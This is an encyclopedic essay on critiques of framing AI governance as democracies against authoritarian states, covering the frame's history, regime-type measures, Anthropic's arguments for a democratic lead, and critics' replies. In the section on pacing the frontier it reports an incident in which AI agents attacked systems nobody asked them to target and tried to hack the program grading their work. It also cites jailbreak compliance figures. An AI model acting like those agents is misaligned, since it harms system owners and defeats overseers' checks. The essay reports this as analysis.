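# Critiques of the Democracy-versus-Authoritarianism Frame in AI Governance

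## What the frame claims and where it came from

The democracy-versus-authoritarianism frame ("the frame") is the practice of describing the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, by which its users mostly mean China. American officials, AI companies and foreign-policy think tanks, along with some politicians in Japan and Europe, use the frame to argue for limits on chip sales, alliances among democracies and faster construction of data centres. Critics doubt the contrast, the policies or both.

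JD Vance, the US vice president, used the frame at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities" (transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Three months later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered partnerships to countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails", as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. The partnerships would build data centres and run local versions of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), the company also argued that the programme would help the United States counter China's influence. The summary of *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, begins, "Democracies,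 not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

These speakers mean different things by the democratic side. Vance means a country, saying in a speech quoted by Fox News (2025) that "American AI will not be co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship". OpenAI defines democratic AI by features of the product and its market, such as people's freedom to choose how they direct an AI system and a bar on governments using AI to amass control. Anthropic means elected governments.

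### Two claims in one

The frame combines two claims. The *comparative claim* is that democracies and authoritarian states use AI in importantly different ways because their forms of government differ. The *strategic claim* is that democracies should therefore stay ahead in AI and write its rules.

The word "because" makes the comparative claim causal. If the police in an authoritarian state run far more facial-recognition cameras than the police in a neighbouring democracy, that alone does not establish the claim, since the authoritarian state might simply be richer. Someone who makes the claim is saying that the form of government explains the difference, and usually names institutional checks as the mechanism. These are bodies and procedures that can stop, expose or punish a government's act, such as courts, legislatures, elections and the press.

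Even if checks do restrain democracies, the strategic claim that democracies should try to stay ahead depends on three further premises. Democracies have to be able to hold a lead. The leader's rules have to spread to other countries, or at least bind the most dangerous systems. And the effort to stay ahead must not do more damage than the lead prevents.

A person can accept the comparative claim and reject the strategic one. A German official might believe that German courts would strike down the kind of facial-recognition surveillance that Chinese police use on an entire ethnic minority. The same official might still prefer to negotiate limits with Beijing, because he thinks trying to outpace China would push companies in both countries to release dangerous systems before testing them. The reverse is only partly possible. An American who sees no great difference between how states use AI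 may still want the United States to lead out of national interest, but that position no longer relies on the comparative claim, as the strategic claim does.

Policy arguments about the strategic claim are mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A main policy tool is export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to certain countries. Anthropic points out that US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company can still train models on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia.

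People who accept both claims can still disagree about what to do. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* compares two chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to spread American AI to friendly countries before an authoritarian supplier gets there, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic emphasizes keeping chips out of China. Many people who use the frame add the race narrative, in which states, chiefly the United States and China, are competing for AI and one of them will win. The frame does not require this narrative, because one can think that democracies should set the rules without believing that one country will win.

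### From "digital authoritarianism" to "democratic AI"

The vocabulary is older than today's AI systems and began in writing about the internet. Freedom House, a US organisation that scores countries on political freedom, titled its 2018 survey of internet freedom *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*. In it, Adrian Shahbaz (2018) used "digital authoritarianism" to describe governments controlling their citizens through technology, and wrote that a group of countries was "embracing the Chinese model of extensive censorship and automated surveillance systems".

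Shahbaz added the idea that China was exporting a model. On this account, China was not only censoring its own internet but also training foreign officials (from 36 of the 65 countries in the survey), and its companies were selling facial recognition and data-analysis tools to governments with poor human rights records. Shahbaz treated AI as one surveillance tool among several. This version of the comparative claim included a good deal of self-criticism, since Shahbaz also worried about private data collection in democracies and wanted users to be able to resist intrusion by both governments and corporations. The proposed remedies were data protection, digital literacy and cooperation between governments, companies and civil society.

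The strategic claim became prominent two years later. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Google executive Jared Cohen argued that autocracies had caught up in technology, with China now America's peer, while democracies had failed to coordinate. They claimed that whoever shaped the use of AI and other new technologies would have an economic, military and political advantage for decades.

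Cohen and Fontaine proposed a club called the "T-12". Its members would be countries with top technology sectors, advanced economies and a commitment to liberal democracy: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. They modeled it on the G7, an informal group that grew out of a meeting of four finance ministers in 1973. The members would share information about supply chains, agree on standards for technologies such as facial recognition, and coordinate investment and export controls. They could still work cautiously with illiberal states on AI safety or climate change.

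Fontaine responded to likely objections at an event later that month, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020). These were that plenty of international groups already existed, that democracies disagreed among themselves about privacy and free speech, and that an explicitly democratic club might provoke the autocracies. Fontaine thought none of these objections was strong enough, given the stakes. Akira Amari, a senior Japanese legislator, put the strategic claim plainly: "we must develop critical technologies earlier than authoritarian nations".

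Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, agreed that a coalition was needed but thought the problem was that democratic governments had hardly governed technology at all. They had left it to authoritarian governments and, within the democracies themselves, to private companies. Schaake therefore wanted a coalition that would work out a democratic way of governing technology, whereas the CNAS proposal chose members by technological capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations, another US think tank, published a commentary that accepted the goal of countering China's digital rise but questioned whether a club of ten or twelve mostly Western countries was the right way to pursue it, since the contest would play out in countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil.

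The frame gained official standing in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which had a mandate to advise the US president and Congress, delivered its final report. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission (Rachel Leach, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, 2026). The commissioners wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). In the chapter summaries of *The Final Report*, they warned that "techno-authoritarian governance" was gaining ground abroad.

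The commission turned the idea of a club into policy proposals. *A Favorable International Technology Order*, NSCAI's chapter on alliances, called for the State Department to lead an international technology strategy centred on an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded countries. Members would align their policies in seven areas, including technical standards, joint research, data-sharing and export controls. A linked Digital Democracy Initiative would steer foreign aid towards alternatives to Chinese-built digital infrastructure.

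The commissioners saw risks within democracies too. They listed democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of institutional checks in a state that still holds elections, as one of the five parts of what they called the authoritarian challenge. They also asked for safeguards at home, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) lists as impact assessments and audits of the government's own AI systems, and a route to redress for people whom those systems harm.

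AI companies then adopted this language. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and describes witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry, who dismissed rival approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. In July 2024 Altman published an opinion article in *The Washington Post* on the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. In a passage that Fortune (2024) quoted, Altman wrote that "democratic AI has a lead over authoritarian AI" because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to innovate. Altman was using the form of government to explain who was ahead, whereas Shahbaz had used it to explain how states use technology. Altman also applied the word "democratic" to the technology instead of the state, so that a company could now sell "democratic AI". OpenAI's later paper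 on security openly states a commercial aim, to build "a broad international coalition to promote U.S.-built democratic AI".

Vance's Paris speech still cast authoritarian regimes as the adversary but changed much of the rest of the frame. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities: making American AI the global "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and growth that benefits workers. A coalition of democracies is not on the list. Vance instead warned other governments individually that partnering with authoritarian regimes would expose their information infrastructure. He also wanted lighter rules at home, while the 2021 commissioners had wanted audits and redress. Both positions rest on a contrast with authoritarian states, so accepting that contrast does not settle how a democracy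 should regulate AI at home.

### How researchers measure regime type

Anyone who uses the frame needs a way to classify whole states as democratic, authoritarian or something in between. This classification is called regime type, and the two best-known sources for it are V-Dem and Freedom House.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks country experts many narrow questions, such as whether the government complies with the highest court's rulings or how much it tries to censor the media. A statistical model combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1, correcting for differences in how harshly experts grade. The Liberal Democracy Index combines a score for elections with a score for civil liberties and limits on the executive. Part of the formula multiplies the two scores, so good courts cannot fully make up for sham elections.

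V-Dem also uses this material to sort states into four categories. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its chief executive or legislature. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair, or the freedoms that make them meaningful are missing. An electoral democracy meets both conditions, and a liberal democracy also has effective limits on the executive, equality before the law and protection of individual liberties. The boundary between autocracy and democracy depends partly on a cut-off of 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index.

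Freedom House uses a simpler method. For its yearly survey *Freedom in the World*, its analysts give each country up to four points on each of 25 questions, ten on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties. The total out of 100 is the country's score, and the two subtotals determine whether Freedom House calls it Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

In both systems the category contains less information than the score. Two countries at 0.49 and 0.51 on V-Dem's electoral index can fall on opposite sides of the democracy threshold while being nearly alike. A country that drops from 0.85 to 0.55 may still be classified as a democracy throughout. Backsliding of this kind changes a yes-or-no label only when a country crosses the threshold, which is one reason to look at V-Dem's recent scores for the United States as well as its category.

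Freedom House's separate index of internet freedom shows how much change can be lost when countries are sorted into categories. It does not measure regime type, but it has a similar design, with 21 questions, a score, and three categories. In the 2018 edition, Shahbaz reported that 26 of 65 countries had declined and 19 had improved. Of these, Shahbaz named four that changed category: the Philippines and Kenya fell to Partly Free, Armenia rose to Free, and the Gambia rose to Partly Free. The United States lost points that year, but Shahbaz still described its internet as free.

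Borderline cases matter for the frame because a contest between two camps requires a list of members. India was on Cohen and Fontaine's list in October 2020. Within six months, Freedom House had lowered India's rating from Free to Partly Free, and V-Dem had reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy.

A score still applies to a whole state, while much of the argument about AI concerns particular acts, such as building a police database, ordering the removal of posts, or buying spyware. Some scholars therefore speak of authoritarian practices, meaning acts that weaken accountability or silence people, whatever kind of state commits them. A country whose government commits such an act can still count as a liberal democracy by V-Dem's measure.

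## The case that democracies must lead in AI

Anthropic has made the fullest case for the strategic claim, in its May 2026 paper and in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in AI by controlling the supply of chips. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic wanted the next summit to centre on the "need for democracies to keep the lead". The case begins with what AI could do for a dictator, then moves to what democracies could gain in negotiations if they held the lead.

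### Repression without enforcers

A ruler who wants to watch millions of people and punish the disloyal needs police officers, censors and soldiers, who cost money and sometimes refuse orders. Anthropic argues that this dependence on human enforcers has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove that limit. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. He thinks such repression could become permanent, which makes sense if a regime that no longer needs people's cooperation has little to fear from losing it.

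China is the main worry because it combines authoritarian government with the second-best AI in the world. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. Anthropic's example is Xinjiang, the region in western China where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. China built that system before today's frontier models existed, so a state can evidently build extensive surveillance without them. Anthropic predicts that frontier AI will make such systems cheaper and more pervasive, and that China will keep exporting them to other autocrats.

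This part of the case applies to any government that wants to get rid of its critics. It favours democracies only if their institutional checks would stop them from doing the same thing, which is the comparative claim. It is also a better argument for keeping AI away from authoritarian governments than for being ahead of them. If a Chinese ministry gets a good enough surveillance model in 2029 instead of 2027, the people it watches are spared two years of that surveillance, but an American company's better model doesn't help them after that. A lead therefore has to be useful for something besides delay.

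### Who writes the rules

Anthropic's next premise is that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for developing and using it. Its two scenarios for 2028 give some idea of how this would work.

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company reaches a major new capability in 2028, Chinese companies do not match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules. Other countries buy American AI because it is the best. As more of them join the democratic coalition, it becomes more attractive to the rest, and its lead grows.

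In the second scenario, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. They have trained models on American chips, smuggled into China or rented in data centres abroad, and have copied American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing adopts these slightly weaker models in its economy and army faster than democracies adopt theirs. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap systems that are good enough for many poorer countries, which gives China influence there.

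Anthropic thinks the first scenario is within reach because China lacks computing power. It cites an analysis estimating that Huawei would produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's, but conceded that such estimates are uncertain.

The second scenario does not fit the simple form of the premise, because in it China gains influence over AI's rules while its models are still behind. Anthropic accepts that having the best models is not enough. It describes competition on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval that AI may cause. A more defensible premise would be that the countries supplying the AI the world uses will shape its rules, and that having the best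 models helps a country become a supplier.

A lead in AI only gives governments time to write rules, which they may not want to do. In September 2026, President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Anthropic objects to calling the competition a "race" because a race has a finish line, after which one side has won for good, and the company expects an ongoing contest for advantage. The distinction matters because people who believe in a finish line can justify almost any risk to cross it first. But Anthropic doesn't keep to the distinction, since the same paper describes a "race for compute" and a brief opportunity to "lock in" a lead, which would then compound as the best models helped to build their successors. If a lead does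 compound in this way, securing one is close to crossing a finish line.

### Room for caution

The third part of the case concerns safety. Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese companies are nearly even, both will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A company that is a year ahead can use some of that time for testing.

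Anthropic adds that the Chinese companies trailing the American ones are less careful. Only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model from that year complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those figures are old by the standards of AI, but Anthropic also cites an April 2026 assessment in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. These results are evidence that Chinese companies have weaker safeguards, but they provide little evidence about whether American companies would use a longer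 lead to be more careful, and a longer lead doesn't help if the effort to get it makes everyone move faster.

### Better terms in negotiations

Anthropic calls a lead in AI a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead, because Washington can then influence what others do. Amodei's June essay describes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI among themselves, for instance through joint approval of new medicines, and deny chips to outsiders. Countries less naturally aligned with them could join by accepting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

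Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 offers a limited test of this argument. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By November the two governments had agreed on the channel, and Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They made no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

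So the two countries could agree on something without the commanding lead that Anthropic wants. It is hard to say whether a bigger lead would have won more concessions. A China that was two years behind might concede more, or it might refuse to sign rules that kept it in second place. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that verifying an agreement requires seeing what happens where the risks are, including in countries outside the coalition, and that those countries are more likely to comply with rules they helped shape.

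### Spending the lead

In September 2026 Amodei changed his advice about what to do with a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. First, AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

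His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
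3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In this plan, the strategic claim still limits how much democracies can slow down. Amodei thinks they can slow only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because China would pull ahead if they slowed by more. Democracies can therefore use the time their lead gives them to work on safety, and export controls extend that lead.

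Amodei made the idea specific in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Amodei's essay restates the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". It also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A week later, Amodei backed a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

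Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude follow once AI's self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would total twelve weeks, which fits within a lead of several months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be smaller, because companies could do other work while they waited. Still, the law Amodei wants could use up most of the lead Anthropic wants if China did not slow down too. The voluntary wait hardly requires a lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

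Other critics think Amodei is slowing down too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who wants the United States to win. Leavy and Amodei both want democracies ahead of China, but they disagree about whether a lead is useful if nobody is willing to give up some of it by slowing down.

### Limits on democratic governments

Amodei does not think that democracies can be trusted with powerful AI as they are. His June essay warns that existing constitutional protections are "not fully equipped" to stop someone from using AI to seize power, and proposes new limits for the United States:

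- Fully autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, would have to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the judiciary might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems themselves to respond to legitimate oversight.
- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons at home, ideally even for law enforcement. Amodei accepts that a democracy may need them against a foreign enemy.
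- Agencies could no longer buy the data that Americans share with private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing regulatory or legal action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as whatever the government was using in the case.

Countries would need similar safeguards to belong to the coalition. Amodei also wants checks on companies, and in January he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

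These proposals make the case more consistent, since the worry about enforcers that cannot refuse orders applies to American drones too. They also make it conditional. If democracies should lead because of their institutional checks, and AI can bypass those checks, then new limits must arrive at about the same time as the new systems. Amodei complains that legislation takes years while AI changes in months. A government can tighten export controls and extend its lead long before it passes any law on its own drones.

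### Others who want the lead

Sam Altman of OpenAI also wants democracies to lead, though he stresses exporting American AI more than chip controls. He and Amodei have moved closer together on pacing. In reply to the September essay, Altman said that OpenAI also thought the industry should pace the frontier and would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

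American officials put the danger of losing in stronger terms. In June, Bessent said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The same month, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks expressed concern that China was eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*). In September, Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). By October, he was criticising "alarmism" about AI and calling greater cooperation with China desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

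Amodei has cited Bessent in support of his view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. But Bessent's warnings are about China, and an American could share them without having any opinion about how regime type affects the use of AI. Anthropic says it is concerned about any powerful authoritarian system with frontier AI. The two positions would lead to different conclusions if China became a democracy or the United States stopped being one.

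The companies gain from some of the policies they recommend. Anthropic's May paper asks the government to tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI. These measures would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, protect its models from cheap imitation and help it sell abroad. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race among AI companies and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to every company can benefit the leader, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". These interests don't refute the argument, and the delay in training may well have hurt the company. But they are a good reason to want independent evidence for Anthropic's forecasts, especially the forecast that its preferred policies would produce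 a lead of 12 to 24 months.

### From a lead to domination

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. In *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay, he objects that "lead" has no clear meaning. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. The advantage that matters in a conflict is a specific gap in what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from.

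Bauschard also argues that Amodei skips a step when he writes that a China ahead in AI could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. A country that wants drones needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and military units, and a better benchmark score does not supply them.

The best reply is in Amodei's June essay. He imagines AI equal to a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on weapons research, drone manufacture, military strategy, and so on. A nation three years behind could then be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. On this account, AI leads to military power by doing the research and engineering behind better weapons and factories. The link is almost direct in cyberattacks, because nobody has to build a factory. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can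 find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure, which is the kind of specific gap Bauschard asks for.

The reply works when countries with extremely powerful AI are years apart, but it is much weaker when they are several months apart. It is also weaker for drones than for cyberattacks, because even brilliant designers must wait for someone to mine the minerals and build the factory. Someone who expects AI to soon improve itself very quickly can answer that a few months may come to matter as much as years once did, but then the argument depends on that forecast.

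The reply also makes another of Bauschard's worries more serious. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. The closer a lead would come to Marines against swordsmen, the more reason the side falling behind has to act early. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, and it might do so once it exists, but the danger Bauschard describes arises while the United States is still acquiring that advantage.

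The comparison with the Marines doesn't depend on regime type, so it gives China as good a reason to want a lead as it gives the United States. To support the strategic claim, Amodei also has to show that a democracy with this much power would use it better than an autocracy would, both at home and abroad.

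## The case that the frame misdescribes how states use AI

Critics dispute the claim that a democracy would use the power of AI better than an autocracy would. Most say only that democracies also use digital technology in ways people associate with dictatorships, and one well-documented case from a democracy is enough to establish that. A few come close to saying that there is no real difference. Supporting that stronger claim requires comparing how often each kind of state does such things, how severely, and what happens to the officials responsible. Critics often argue for the weaker claim but leave readers with the impression that they have established the stronger one.

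### Practices and regimes

Glasius and Michaelsen (2018), in *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, propose studying what agencies and companies do instead of starting from whether a country is labeled authoritarian. They think much research on authoritarianism is circular. If scholars define authoritarian states as those without free and fair elections, and then look for authoritarianism only in those states, they can't find it anywhere else.

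Glasius and Michaelsen define a practice as a pattern of actions that people in an organisation keep up over time, with a shared understanding of what is allowed. Years of lying by several officials may count as a practice, but one official's lie does not. They distinguish two kinds of practice by the harm done. An *illiberal* practice infringes on a person's autonomy and dignity, which makes it a human rights problem. An *authoritarian* practice sabotages accountability by preventing people from finding out what those with power over them are doing, or from questioning and judging it.

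Their example of each comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. For years it collected enormous amounts of data, mostly on foreigners but also on Americans. It tapped undersea cables, ordered companies to share records and pressed manufacturers to build secret ways into their products. Glasius and Michaelsen call surveillance arbitrary, and therefore illiberal, when it does not follow a precise, specific and proportionate legal procedure. To read someone's messages, an agency would need a warrant that names the person, states a purpose and expires. Mass collection cannot meet this standard because it is "like fishing with a dragnet rather than a rod".

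The authoritarian practice was the secrecy and lying about the programme. In early 2013 a member of Congress asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that contradicted this, Clapper said he had given the "least untruthful" answer available. He also released a fact sheet about how the government obtained data from internet companies, and withdrew it two weeks later. Beyond the harm that surveillance did to the people whose data the NSA collected, the lies harmed every voter who might have wanted to stop it.

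Silencing people counts as both illiberal and authoritarian. In Britain, for example, officers at Heathrow Airport held the partner of Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who published Snowden's documents, for nine hours under an anti-terrorism law. The government also threatened *The Guardian* with legal action, and the newspaper's editors destroyed hard drives containing copies of the files while government agents watched.

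If Glasius and Michaelsen are right, nobody can infer that an agency is accountable from its country's regime type. The NSA case also reveals a gap in the mechanism behind the comparative claim, because even when institutional checks work well for citizens, they may do little for people in other countries. American law explicitly allowed the agency to spy on foreigners abroad, and a Brazilian whose emails it collected had no vote in American elections.

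But none of this contradicts the comparative claim. Glasius and Michaelsen expect authoritarian practices to be more widespread and sustained under authoritarian rule, and they do not want to replace the classification of regimes. Their definitions come from *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (Glasius 2018), which was written partly to distinguish real threats to democracy from "interpretations imbued by left-liberal prejudice". Under these definitions, critics of democracies cannot call a policy authoritarian just because they dislike it; the policy must also damage accountability.

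### Which critics deny the difference

Several later writers make the same limited point, that authoritarian digital practices can also appear in democracies. Hintz and Milan, in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, describe data-based surveillance in Western democracies as an authoritarian and illiberal practice that grows out of collaboration between states and industry. G'sell (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, takes China and Russia as the standard examples but adds that democratic governments and dominant technology companies can adopt the same tactics. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, extend the point to AI. They find features that enable authoritarian practices in systems from both democracies and autocracies, "albeit in varying configurations".

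In *China in Global Tech Discourse*, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak want to hold both American and Chinese actors accountable, and they regard disputes over whose harms are worse as "whataboutery". The three are associated with the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry. Their position is reasonable for someone defending victims, since an American wrongly arrested because of a faulty face match gains nothing from hearing that abuses in Xinjiang are worse. But a government deciding where its companies may sell surveillance equipment has to compare harms, and refusing to compare them is not evidence that the two sides are alike.

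The socialist magazine Jacobin comes closest to saying that there is no real difference between democratic and authoritarian states. Its 2022 article *Biden's Campaign for “Digital Democracy” Is Really a Giveaway to Big Tech* argues that talk of democracy defeating high-tech dictatorship conceals a US effort to remain "the leader in global surveillance" and open foreign markets to American companies. It adds that the United States and other electoral democracies carry out indiscriminate mass surveillance around the world.

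Even this is mainly an argument about what America does abroad. It does not show that an American who insults the president online runs the same risk as a Chinese citizen who insults Xi Jinping. Defenders of the comparative claim reply that the scale and purpose of surveillance differ. Tech Policy Press' *Autocrats' Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society* quotes the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, which calls China's violations of religious freedom "unique" because of how much the government has relied on digital and biometric technology. A US government commission is not a neutral judge of China, and its statement concerns only religious freedom. Still, anyone who claims the two countries are equivalent needs evidence of similar repression inside the US, which the NSA's interception of foreign communications does not provide.

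### Abuses at home and private power

Whittaker and colleagues also argue that the contrast between a "democratic West" and China shields American technology companies. If China is the main danger, any restriction on an American company can be portrayed as helping China.

There is good evidence that companies argue this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, OpenAI sent the Trump administration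 policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times. They presented beating China as a reason to build data centres faster and to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

At one of the Senate hearings that Leach studied, Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the AI company DeepMedia, cautioned senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach", meaning state-driven regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes someone else's advice to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". So opponents of regulation have called it both Chinese and European. Most European countries are democracies, so regime type does not explain the objection to these rules.

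This shows that the frame is useful to companies that want less regulation. It doesn't show that the comparison with China is false, and Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race narrative have legitimate concerns. It is also harder to show that a law failed because of the frame than to show that companies used the frame to oppose it.

Some people who use the frame also address abuses at home. The 2021 commission wanted audits of the American government's AI. Amodei goes further in his January 2026 essay. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This makes the contrast with China a standard for judging American agencies. Gupta used the same contrast to argue against regulation, so what it hides depends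 a great deal on who uses it.

A more basic objection is that regime type classifies states, while private companies own many of the most powerful AI systems. Glasius and Michaelsen (2018) considered Facebook and Google at least complicit in illiberal surveillance, but left open whether the companies' secret algorithms distorted information enough to count as an authoritarian practice. Regilme's *The digital oligarchic public sphere* (2026) concerns the power that technology billionaires exercise over public debate through proprietary algorithms. Citizens cannot vote out the owner of a social network, so a country could score well on V-Dem's indices even if a few owners had great influence over what its citizens read. Companies also work across regime types, as American ones do in their partnerships with Gulf monarchies.

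The best answer is that private power depends partly on regime type. A democratic legislature can regulate a company or break it up, and a company in a democracy can publicly refuse a government's request. On this view, the comparison should cover what companies and governments can do to each other. Research on digital authoritarianism also considers companies. Ogden and Hagen's collection *Digital Repression*, for example, includes a chapter by Shahbaz on private-sector complicity. But a legislature's power over companies matters little if it is never used, and Whittaker and colleagues think arguments about China are one reason legislators hold back.

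### A country can stop being a democracy

The list of democracies may not be permanent, though people who use the frame often write as if it were. India was reclassified within six months of appearing on Cohen and Fontaine's list, and the United States gives another reason to doubt this permanence. Dall'Agnola (2024) was introducing a collection of research on technology companies and democratic backsliding when Donald Trump won the presidential election, and in *Illiberal Technologies* quoted a US colleague who called the moment an "illiberal turning point".

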